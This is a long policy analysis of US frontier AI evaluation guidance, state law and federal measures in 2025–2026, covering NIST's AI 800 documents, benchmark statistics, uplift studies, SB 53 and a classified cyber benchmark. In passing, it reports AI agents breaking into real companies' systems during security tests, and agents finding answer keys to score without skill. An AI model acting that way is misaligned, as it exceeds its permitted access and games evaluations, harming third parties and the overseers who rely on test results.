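The Forum's members sometimes knew more than the government. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum warned that models with autonomous abilities might take unexpected actions "even in controlled settings", before any release, and recommended isolated test environments with strict limits on outside access. NIST's 2024 draft had no practice on isolating tests. But in 2026, models from four of the six members broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The companies had recommended the right precaution a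 year earlier, but nobody outside was checking whether they followed it.

The main objection to the arrangement is that the companies set their own requirements. The reports are full of qualifications, such as "where appropriate" and "may choose to", that seem to allow whatever each member already does. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and that nothing compels either to follow its framework. The Amazon example supports the first point. The second matters more as lawmakers start to refer to industry practice, because vague wording could then weaken a legal duty.

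The Forum can partly answer its critics. It has a policy against lobbying, although it responds to government consultations, and it presents its technical reports mainly as descriptions of current practice. In June 2025 it wrote that companies can explain their thresholds, but that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". This is a considerable concession, but the Forum has not proposed who should decide.

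The Frontier Model Forum defended moving baselines by arguing that developers might be unable to sustain a fixed limit without industry-wide or international standards. If so, each company has a reason to loosen its limits when a competitor does, and an association of those competitors is badly placed to prevent this.

A standards committee could still make good use of this work by requiring the five components of a framework, adopting the distinction between a model's maximum ability and its behaviour with safeguards in place, and turning the companies' testing experience into a detailed procedure. Outsiders could also have a say in the limits through INCITS 594, the planned American standard, since its drafting is open to them.

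## NIST's narrower guidance on measurement, 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's members ran similar tests in 2025, but they could score the same benchmark differently and compared results with different baselines. In 2026 NIST worked on this narrower problem of measurement and released four documents, each on one kind of measurement. It left AI 800-1 as a draft.

| Document | Released | Subject | Question from AI 800-1 that it bears on |
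|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | 30 January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Can the new model do something dangerous that the old one couldn't? |
| AI 800-3 | February 2026 | Statistical models for test results | How far does a score apply beyond the questions in the test? |
| AI 800-4 | March 2026 | Monitoring after deployment | Are people misusing the released model? |
| SP 2400-801 (draft) | 24 November 2026 | Uplift studies | How much does the model help a person? |

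A tester can use any one of these four without accepting the whole of AI 800-1, and NIST can revise one without reopening the others. But they are less closely tied to decisions than AI 800-1, which was meant to help a developer get from a test result to a choice about release, however vaguely. None of the four is about how much risk to accept.

### Automated benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a set of tasks that a computer gives to a model and then grades. NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at outside testing firms and at companies that build or deploy AI. NIST drew on its centre's experience testing frontier models with leading American developers. The announcement mentions decisions about buying and using AI systems, but not misuse.

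The draft has three parts and a glossary. The first covers defining an evaluation's objective and selecting benchmarks, the second covers running them, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results.

In the ransomware example, the objective comes first because it determines which tasks the developer should use. To show that its new model is no better than the old one at finding software flaws, a developer needs a benchmark on which the old model scores perhaps 40 per cent, so that the new one can score higher or lower. If the developer wants to show that the model can't break into well-defended software at all, it needs very hard tasks, and the result is reassuring only if the model fails them.

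Running the test involves many small choices that can change the score. Two testers with the same 100 puzzles could report scores of 40 and 55 because one gave the model an hour per puzzle and the other gave it a day. If testers report the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts, readers can at least see why two scores differ. Someone should also read a sample of what the model did, because an agent that finds an answer key gets full marks without showing any skill at the task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to problems they were stuck on.

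NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and said they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also planned guidelines for other types of evaluation, and the draft on uplift studies is one of these.

NIST's questions to readers of AI 800-2 were more modest than the disputes over AI 800-1. It asked which practices were established and which were only emerging, a distinction close to the labels SIIA had requested in 2024. It also asked which other terms the field should standardize and when benchmarks are less useful than other tests. Readers had 60 days to respond, until 31 March 2026, and could send anything from a marked-up copy to a list of bullet points.

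NIST's centre did not plan to publish the replies. Outsiders therefore have less information about them than they had about the comments on AI 800-1, unless commenters post their own letters or someone requests them from the government. Even a full set of replies might consist mostly of small corrections, simply because NIST had asked for such corrections.

NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list from an international network that the US centre founded in November 2024. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The list separates key practices from open questions, so readers can tell what the governments agree on and what they don't. AI 800-1 would have been easier to use if NIST had sorted its 21 practices the same way.

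Evaluators who share a method still need tests to run. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If the data stay private, models can't have memorised the answers. In October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. DualChem is much more closely related to misuse than anything in the announcement of AI 800-2.

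### What a score refers to

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that are easy to confuse when reading a benchmark score. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as an estimate of how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and testers have to calculate them differently.

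Suppose a model attempts 50 hacking puzzles 20 times each. It solves 30 of them every time and never solves the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60 per cent, and the tester would learn nothing new by running the same puzzles again.

If the 50 puzzles are a random sample of all similar puzzles, the estimate of 60 per cent for generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. A tester who treated the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence would wrongly report a margin of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 different puzzles, and more attempts at the same 50 would not help.

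NIST recommended considering a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model solves a question depends on two numbers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

A model with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0, and a 27 per cent chance with difficulty 2. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates one fixed ability for each model but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a larger population.

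An average score doesn't show how hard each task is, but a statistical mixed model can estimate this from the results. Such estimates could help explain why two OpenAI models did better in Irregular's tests on tasks labelled "hard" than on those labelled "medium". A tester could use them to check whether the labels were wrong, but would need results from many models rather than just two.

According to Jamison, mixed models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if the tester specifies them correctly. Specifying them correctly is not easy. The equation above assumes that each question is equally difficult for every AI model. If one AI model is good at attacking websites and another at breaking passwords, the same question may be easy for the first and hard for the second, and the estimates will be misleading.

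The larger limit is that results generalize only to "similar questions". Statistical methods can extend a result from 50 puzzles to thousands of the same kind, but not to a company with an alert security team, because the puzzles weren't sampled from a population that includes such companies. AI 800-3 therefore helps with repeatability, which is one of the signs of readiness, and much less with predicting real harm.

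### Monitoring after release

AI 800-4 shifts the focus from testing models before release to monitoring them afterwards. It overlaps with the sixth objective of AI 800-1, which is for developers to look for and respond to misuse. Monitoring can correct a developer's forecast of misuse. For example, a developer that expected no ransomware group to use its model may find that one has.

Measuring how common misuse is and catching the people responsible are different tasks, and a method that is good at one tends to be bad at the other. For the first, a developer can read a random sample of conversations.

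In the earlier example, the ransomware group had 100 of the million security-related conversations in a month. A developer would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of them, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A filter that picks out suspicious conversations will find the group much sooner, but the developer can't calculate a reliable rate of misuse from the conversations it flags, because the developer doesn't know what the filter missed. A developer therefore needs both random sampling and a filter.

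### "SI" in place of "AI"

The title of NIST's newest draft in this group, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, follows the executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in federal documents.

The technology covered is the same. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, applies only to documents that are not statutes, and doesn't require agencies to rewrite old documents. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people, including spam filters. Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than humans, so a reader could think NIST's title refers to something much more advanced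 than a chatbot.

The meaning may also change again. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing laws. Until Congress acts, companies will deal with contracts and state laws that refer to "AI" and federal guidance that refers to "SI". A standard needs stable terms, and an instruction from above changed this one for reasons unrelated to measurement.

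NIST numbers its new "SI" drafts in a Special Publication 2400 series. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released another of these drafts, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and covers attacks on AI agents in particular. The taxonomy concerns attacks on AI systems rather than the use of AI systems to attack others, but NIST wants its vocabulary to inform later standards.

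### Designing an uplift study

NIST is accepting comments on SP 2400-801 until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is twice as long as the one for the first draft of AI 800-1.

Uplift studies are harder to standardise than benchmarks because they test a person using a model. A tester can run the same model on the same puzzle 1,000 times, but people differ in skill, patience and experience with chatbots, and a person who has attempted a task once is no longer new to it. Researchers therefore usually run a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to the model at random so that, on average, the differences between people are spread evenly across the groups.

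Proposals for standardising these trials already exist outside government. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, start from four kinds of validity that social scientists have used for decades:

- statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the difference between the groups could be chance
- internal validity, or whether the model caused the difference
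- construct validity, or whether the task measures the ability that people are worried about
- external validity, or whether the result would hold for other people, models and places

They add a fifth principle, that others should be able to see, repeat and verify the work.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include standardised task libraries and versioned infrastructure, meaning that researchers record exactly which model, tools and tasks each study used.

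A study's results apply mainly to people like its participants. Results from biology students are weak evidence about a violent group with no scientific training, or about an expert who needs help with one step. Even with the right participants, randomisation can produce unbalanced groups in a small study. If 5 of 60 volunteers have useful laboratory experience, there is about a 35 per cent chance that at least four of them end up in the same group. Their experience could account for the entire difference in results between the groups. Researchers can avoid this by sorting volunteers by skill and then randomising within each level.

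The argument about baselines also applies to the choice of control group. Researchers might give that group only textbooks, a search engine, or last year's model. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Meta compared its models with everything available, including competitors' models. A study could cover both baselines by using three groups: one with web search, one that also has an existing model, and one that also has the new model. It would cost about 50% more than a study with two groups, but it would show both the total effect of AI and what the new model adds.

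It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI, because search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries and participants have chatbots on their phones. Suppose a model would raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, but a third of the control group secretly uses one. The control group's rate then rises to about 13 per cent, and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to less than 7. Underestimating uplift is the more dangerous error in a safety study, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

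The opposite problem occurs when people who have the model barely use it. Researchers should still compare everyone who received the model with everyone who didn't, and report the amount of use separately. Comparing only the heavy users with the control group could mislead, because heavy users may be the most diligent participants.

Elicitation means getting a model's full ability out of it, and in an uplift study part of that work falls to the participants. A novice who asks one vague question and gives up will get little from even an excellent model. Training helps, but after a week of expert coaching the participants may no longer be novices. Researchers also have to choose whether to test the model with or without its safeguards, and testing without them is usually more important before release. If the company updates the model halfway through the study, early and late participants will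 have tested different versions.

Biology studies use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so experts must argue that someone who can do the substitute could probably do the real task. A shared library of tasks would at least let researchers compare results across studies, though some tasks would have to stay private.

### Three successes against six

Suppose researchers recruit 60 novices for a harmless laboratory task. Thirty are allowed to search the web, and 3 of them succeed. The other 30 can use both the web and a model, and 6 succeed. The success rates are 10 and 20 per cent, so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points.

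The standard error of that difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 30 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9.1 points. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range from −8 to +28 points. The data fit a model that gets in the novices' way, a model that does nothing, and a model that nearly quadruples their success rate. A method better suited to such small numbers gives almost the same range.

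Nine people succeeded in total, three in one group and six in the other. If the model made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 47 per cent of the time.

A newspaper could accurately report that the model doubled the novices' success rate, and the developer could accurately report that the study found no statistically significant effect. The developer's statement is more dangerous in practice, because readers tend to take "no significant effect" to mean "no effect", and a small study is very likely to find no significant effect whether or not the model is safe.

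With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 3 and 17 points. The study would then show that the model helps, but whether it helps too much would depend on the limit at which the developer had decided to act. The effect would clearly exceed a limit of 2 points, but even 400 participants would be too few to tell whether it exceeds a limit of 15. Researchers can't work out how large a study should be until someone has chosen the effect that matters, which is the kind of limit NIST removed from AI 800-1 in its second draft.

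Scoring partial progress provides more information from the same number of people. For example, in a ten-step task, the control group might complete 4 steps on average and the group with the model 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 steps. With 60 people, the confidence interval for the 1.5-step difference would run from about 0.2 to 2.8, which is enough to show that the model helps. But if everyone who gets further with the model then fails at step eight, the extra progress won't lead to any more successes. A good report would therefore give both the average progress and the number of people who finish the task.

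### How long a result lasts

A 2025 trial shows a difficulty that a larger sample doesn't solve. The research organisation Active Site tested whether language models helped novices with advanced virology work in a laboratory, and found that they didn't. A popular explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. If that were the whole explanation, better chatbots would change very little.

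In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models' advice had become more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, the older model recommended the wrong materials and method, and a newer one recommended the right ones.

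The original result may therefore have been correct about the models of mid-2025 but already out of date when people cited it a year later. Only another trial could show whether better advice would now let novices succeed, since they still have to carry it out. But saved conversations give a good early warning, because researchers can put the old questions to each new model in a few days and repeat the expensive trial when the answers improve enough.

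A useful report should therefore include the exact version of the model, the dates, how participants accessed it, how much training they had, and the scoring rules as they stood before the trial. In a trial with nine successes, reclassifying two borderline attempts could remove most of the uplift or nearly double it, so outsiders have good reason to want the rules beforehand, even though the Frontier Model Forum has doubts about fixing them in advance.

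NIST's own centre has become less open about its results. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had published such reports before, so the danger of publishing some test results in full doesn't explain why it stopped. The draft on uplift studies, released two weeks after the ABC News story, shows that the centre could still publish methods.

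### How anyone would know that guidance works

In January 2026 NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report by Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University. Lane (2026) notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust. In February 2024, one of NIST's advisory committees had recommended a project to develop such measures. Lane wrote about consensus standards, but the reasoning also applies to NIST's guidance, which is not a consensus standard.

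Lane starts with a theory of change, a chain that runs from inputs and activities to outputs, outcomes and goals. For AI 800-2, the inputs would be staff and money, the activity drafting, and the output the document. The outcome might be that testers report their methods and uncertainty more fully. The goal would be better decisions about AI systems, perhaps including fewer releases of dangerous ones. Each link can fail separately. Lane points out that people may ignore a standard because they have never heard of it or because it doesn't suit their purpose, and these problems need quite different remedies.

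To show that guidance caused an improvement, an evaluator needs some idea of what would have happened without it. A randomised trial is difficult when the guidance is free on the internet, since the control group can read it too. Where randomisation isn't possible, Lane suggests constructing a comparison group and measuring both groups before and after.

AI 800-2 covers language models and agents, so tests of image generators might serve as a rough comparison for estimating its effect. Suppose the share of published test reports that state a margin of error rises from 20 to 50 per cent for language models, and from 20 to 35 per cent for image generators. The guidance might then account for 15 of the 30 points, and general improvement in reporting for the rest. This estimate would be too low if people who test image generators had also read AI 800-2, and too high if customers began to demand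 better reports on language models in the same year.

An evaluator could also train 10 of 20 laboratories in the guidance, then ask all 20 to test the same model. If the guidance works, the trained laboratories' scores should be closer together. But with groups this small, even halving the spread of scores would be only borderline statistically significant. The trained laboratories might also agree on a wrong answer, for example because they all used the same flawed benchmark.

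The guidance's effect on misuse probably can't be measured yet. Serious attacks are rare, their number changes for many reasons, and a developer that delays a model because of a well-run test may never learn whether the delay prevented anything. The guidance can still be useful, just as a laboratory manual can be useful even though its value is hard to prove. But for now, any claim that NIST's documents have made AI safer, or have failed to, would be mostly opinion.

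Cost is another obstacle. Lane cites a proposal to spend $5 million a year on evaluating a national research programme with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, a little over 1 per cent of the total. NIST's centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. The same share of the centre's budget would be about $115,000 a year, which could pay for someone to count margins of error in published reports but not for a trial with hundreds of novices in a laboratory.

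## Laws and government tests without a finished standard, 2025 to 2026

Lawmakers and officials acted while most of this guidance was still in draft. The EU and California had developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. The White House turned to the National Security Agency (NSA), which tests models against an unpublished limit.

### Safety frameworks in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 instead. Developers who follow its Safety and Security chapter must write a framework, and METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on that chapter.

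An earlier version of METR's sample framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. In it, the developer identifies a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The developer also promises to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity, to check regularly whether the framework works, and to publish the framework and reports on its models.

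The "unacceptable" level resembles the risk threshold that NIST removed from AI 800-1, but the developer still decides where it begins, using its own test results, threat models and estimates of harm. METR did not believe its sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, which suggests that a company could produce much of the paperwork without making its model safe enough.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its reporting duties cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every year these large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks.

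California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity, which neither NIST nor the Frontier Model Forum had done. According to the summary in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, a catastrophic risk is one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A ransomware group that used a model to do $500 million of damage would fall below the damage threshold. The law does not set a probability of catastrophe above which a company must withhold a model.

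### What a company can cite

Under SB 53, a large developer must also describe how it uses "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Several documents could fit this description at the end of 2026, but all have gaps.

| Words in the law | What a company could cite | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; either draft of AI 800-1 | A finished national document on misuse |
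| International standards | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 42005 | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Industry-consensus best practices | The Frontier Model Forum's papers; elements that company policies share | A common limit on risk |

Under a strict definition of "standard", the first row would be empty, because NIST's documents are guidance rather than consensus standards. INCITS 594, the planned American standard on frontier AI risks, could fill it once the drafters finish.

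A company could also cite whichever draft of AI 800-1 suits it, the 2024 version if it has risk thresholds or the 2025 version if it doesn't, and it would be describing NIST's advice accurately either way.

The requirement in the third row is circular, because California asks companies to describe how they follow practices that they largely wrote, under a law modelled on those practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds shared components, such as capability thresholds and protection for a model's weights. Like the Forum's consensus, this one doesn't cover how much danger from a model is acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and "mirror industrial practice".

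Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks SB 53 requires far too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI wanted federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards.

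The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law on the grounds that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and that disclosure can give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules later. A California State Assembly committee had quoted a warning that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

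The defence is reasonable as long as the disclosures are detailed enough to be compared. Suppose one company reports that its model exploited 20 of 100 unpublished flaws, with an hour for each, and another reports only that its model gives criminals no "meaningful uplift". California could learn something from the first report but almost nothing from the second. The state could require companies to give their test conditions and baselines without choosing a limit itself.

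A year after SB 53 passed, California still had not settled how detailed the frameworks must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed this among the choices the state faced, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The law had by then inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a vague answer in California could spread. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may also redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed result on hacking ability could fall under all four.

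### The classified cyber benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary process for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
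2. Officials assess its hacking ability with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether the model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as banks or power companies, before attackers have the same abilities. The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The Princeton researchers suggested a similar head start for defenders in their 2024 letter to NIST.

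Biden's order set its reporting threshold as an amount of computing power, which any company could calculate. Trump's order uses a level of hacking ability instead, which is much closer to the actual danger. Biden also asked NIST for public guidance, while under Trump's order NIST is only one of the bodies that the agencies in charge consult.

Thirty days should be long enough for cyber tests, since even breaking into Zero Energy, the UK's simulated company network, can take only hours. That would suit biological uplift studies much less well, but the order covers only cyber capabilities. Thirty days is also the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply.

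The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become targets for attackers.

It is less clear how voluntary the process is in practice. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse to take part.

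Agencies finalised the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, as CBS News (2026) reported. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for trusted partners. Companies that took part presumably knew the terms, but rivals, customers and researchers could see only the outline in the order.

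### Secret tasks and secret limits

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the general aims of stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when companies hand over their models, but these protections cover the companies' secrets, not the benchmark.

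The NSA still has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If it published them, later models could memorise the answers. A realistic test might also include unfixed software flaws or methods that foreign spies use, and publishing those would help the people the test is meant to guard against.

The drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes in the test. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks, the threshold is 60 per cent, and a configuration error makes eight of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 28 tasks scores 56 per cent and is not designated, although it solved 67 per cent of the tasks that worked. An independent team that ran the same test would probably notice that no model solved those eight.

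UK AISI disclosed the setup error at Zero Energy, so readers could take it into account without learning how to break into a company.

The NSA could similarly publish the number of tasks, the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question, because a developer that knew it could aim for a score just below it. But a developer can already avoid designation by staying out of a voluntary scheme, so hiding the threshold achieves little unless companies cannot really refuse to take part. In that case, they also have a stronger claim to know the rule that applies to them.

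The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected most to the NSA director both overseeing the threshold and deciding which models have crossed it. The group proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

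This would take some time, but it would probably catch an error like the eight impossible tasks without exposing the test. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because many of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They also couldn't tell the NSA whether 60 per cent was the right limit, because that isn't a purely technical question.

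The federation also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital group that was refused early access could then learn why, and the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so there seems to be little reason to keep them secret.

### The companies' pledge of September 2026

Unlike AI 800-1, the next federal step concerned models that act on their own. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, technology executives signed a pledge at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that their companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

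TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) identifies the pledge as the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities and calls it "morally binding", with no mention of penalties. Companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

The pledge at first had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and in December it agreed a timetable with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

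- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors therefore start up to a month before the standards exist, and each company writes its own standard. One company might require staff to review every cyber test within a day and another a small sample every month, and both could pass their audits. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

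Auditors could still do useful work on unintended hacking, because much of the risk depends on procedures they can observe. They could check whether cyber tests run without internet access, and whether someone verifies this each time, as Anthropic now requires of its outside testers. They would find it far harder to confirm a company's estimate of how much its model helps criminals.

Audits of that kind lack both methods and assessors. In January, Brundage and colleagues (2026) wrote that outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because its evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The institute expected the necessary work, including setting up a system of certified assessors, to take several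 years.

Some groups had already rejected voluntary pledges. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stronger laws. Companies could not opt out of mandatory audits, but auditors would still need a standard to assess them against.

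### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from late 2026, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

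Under this plan, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The proposal compares the examiners to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

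The document reads like an outline for legislation, but it names no author, sponsor or bill number. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and does not mention a hazard scale in any of them. The proposal therefore does not seem to be a bill yet.

A common scale would keep two developers from meaning different things by "significant" help, which is a problem with the companies' own thresholds. The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by the type and amount of material it holds, and an AI model has no comparable quantity. Its hacking ability also depends on its tools.

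Six months is also very short. NIST had about nine months for the first draft of AI 800-1, which contained no numerical limits. Agencies could probably write cyber levels fastest, because they can test them against the 2026 break-ins. A single deadline for cyber and biological levels might make both sets look equally reliable when they aren't.

The three bills in Congress would also give the government power over releases, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ in how much they would rely on standards:

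| Bill | Who would test models | What a model would have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR and FRONTIER would need qualified outside assessors, who are still scarce. SAFE would need enough government staff to test every covered model, and finished standards, which NIST has not produced. Hashim and colleagues considered SAFE the strongest of the three, but noted that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

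The agencies would have to keep revising any scale they published. If the top cyber level had been set at a network like Zero Energy, two OpenAI models would have reached it by December 2026, and officials would have had no higher level for the next model.
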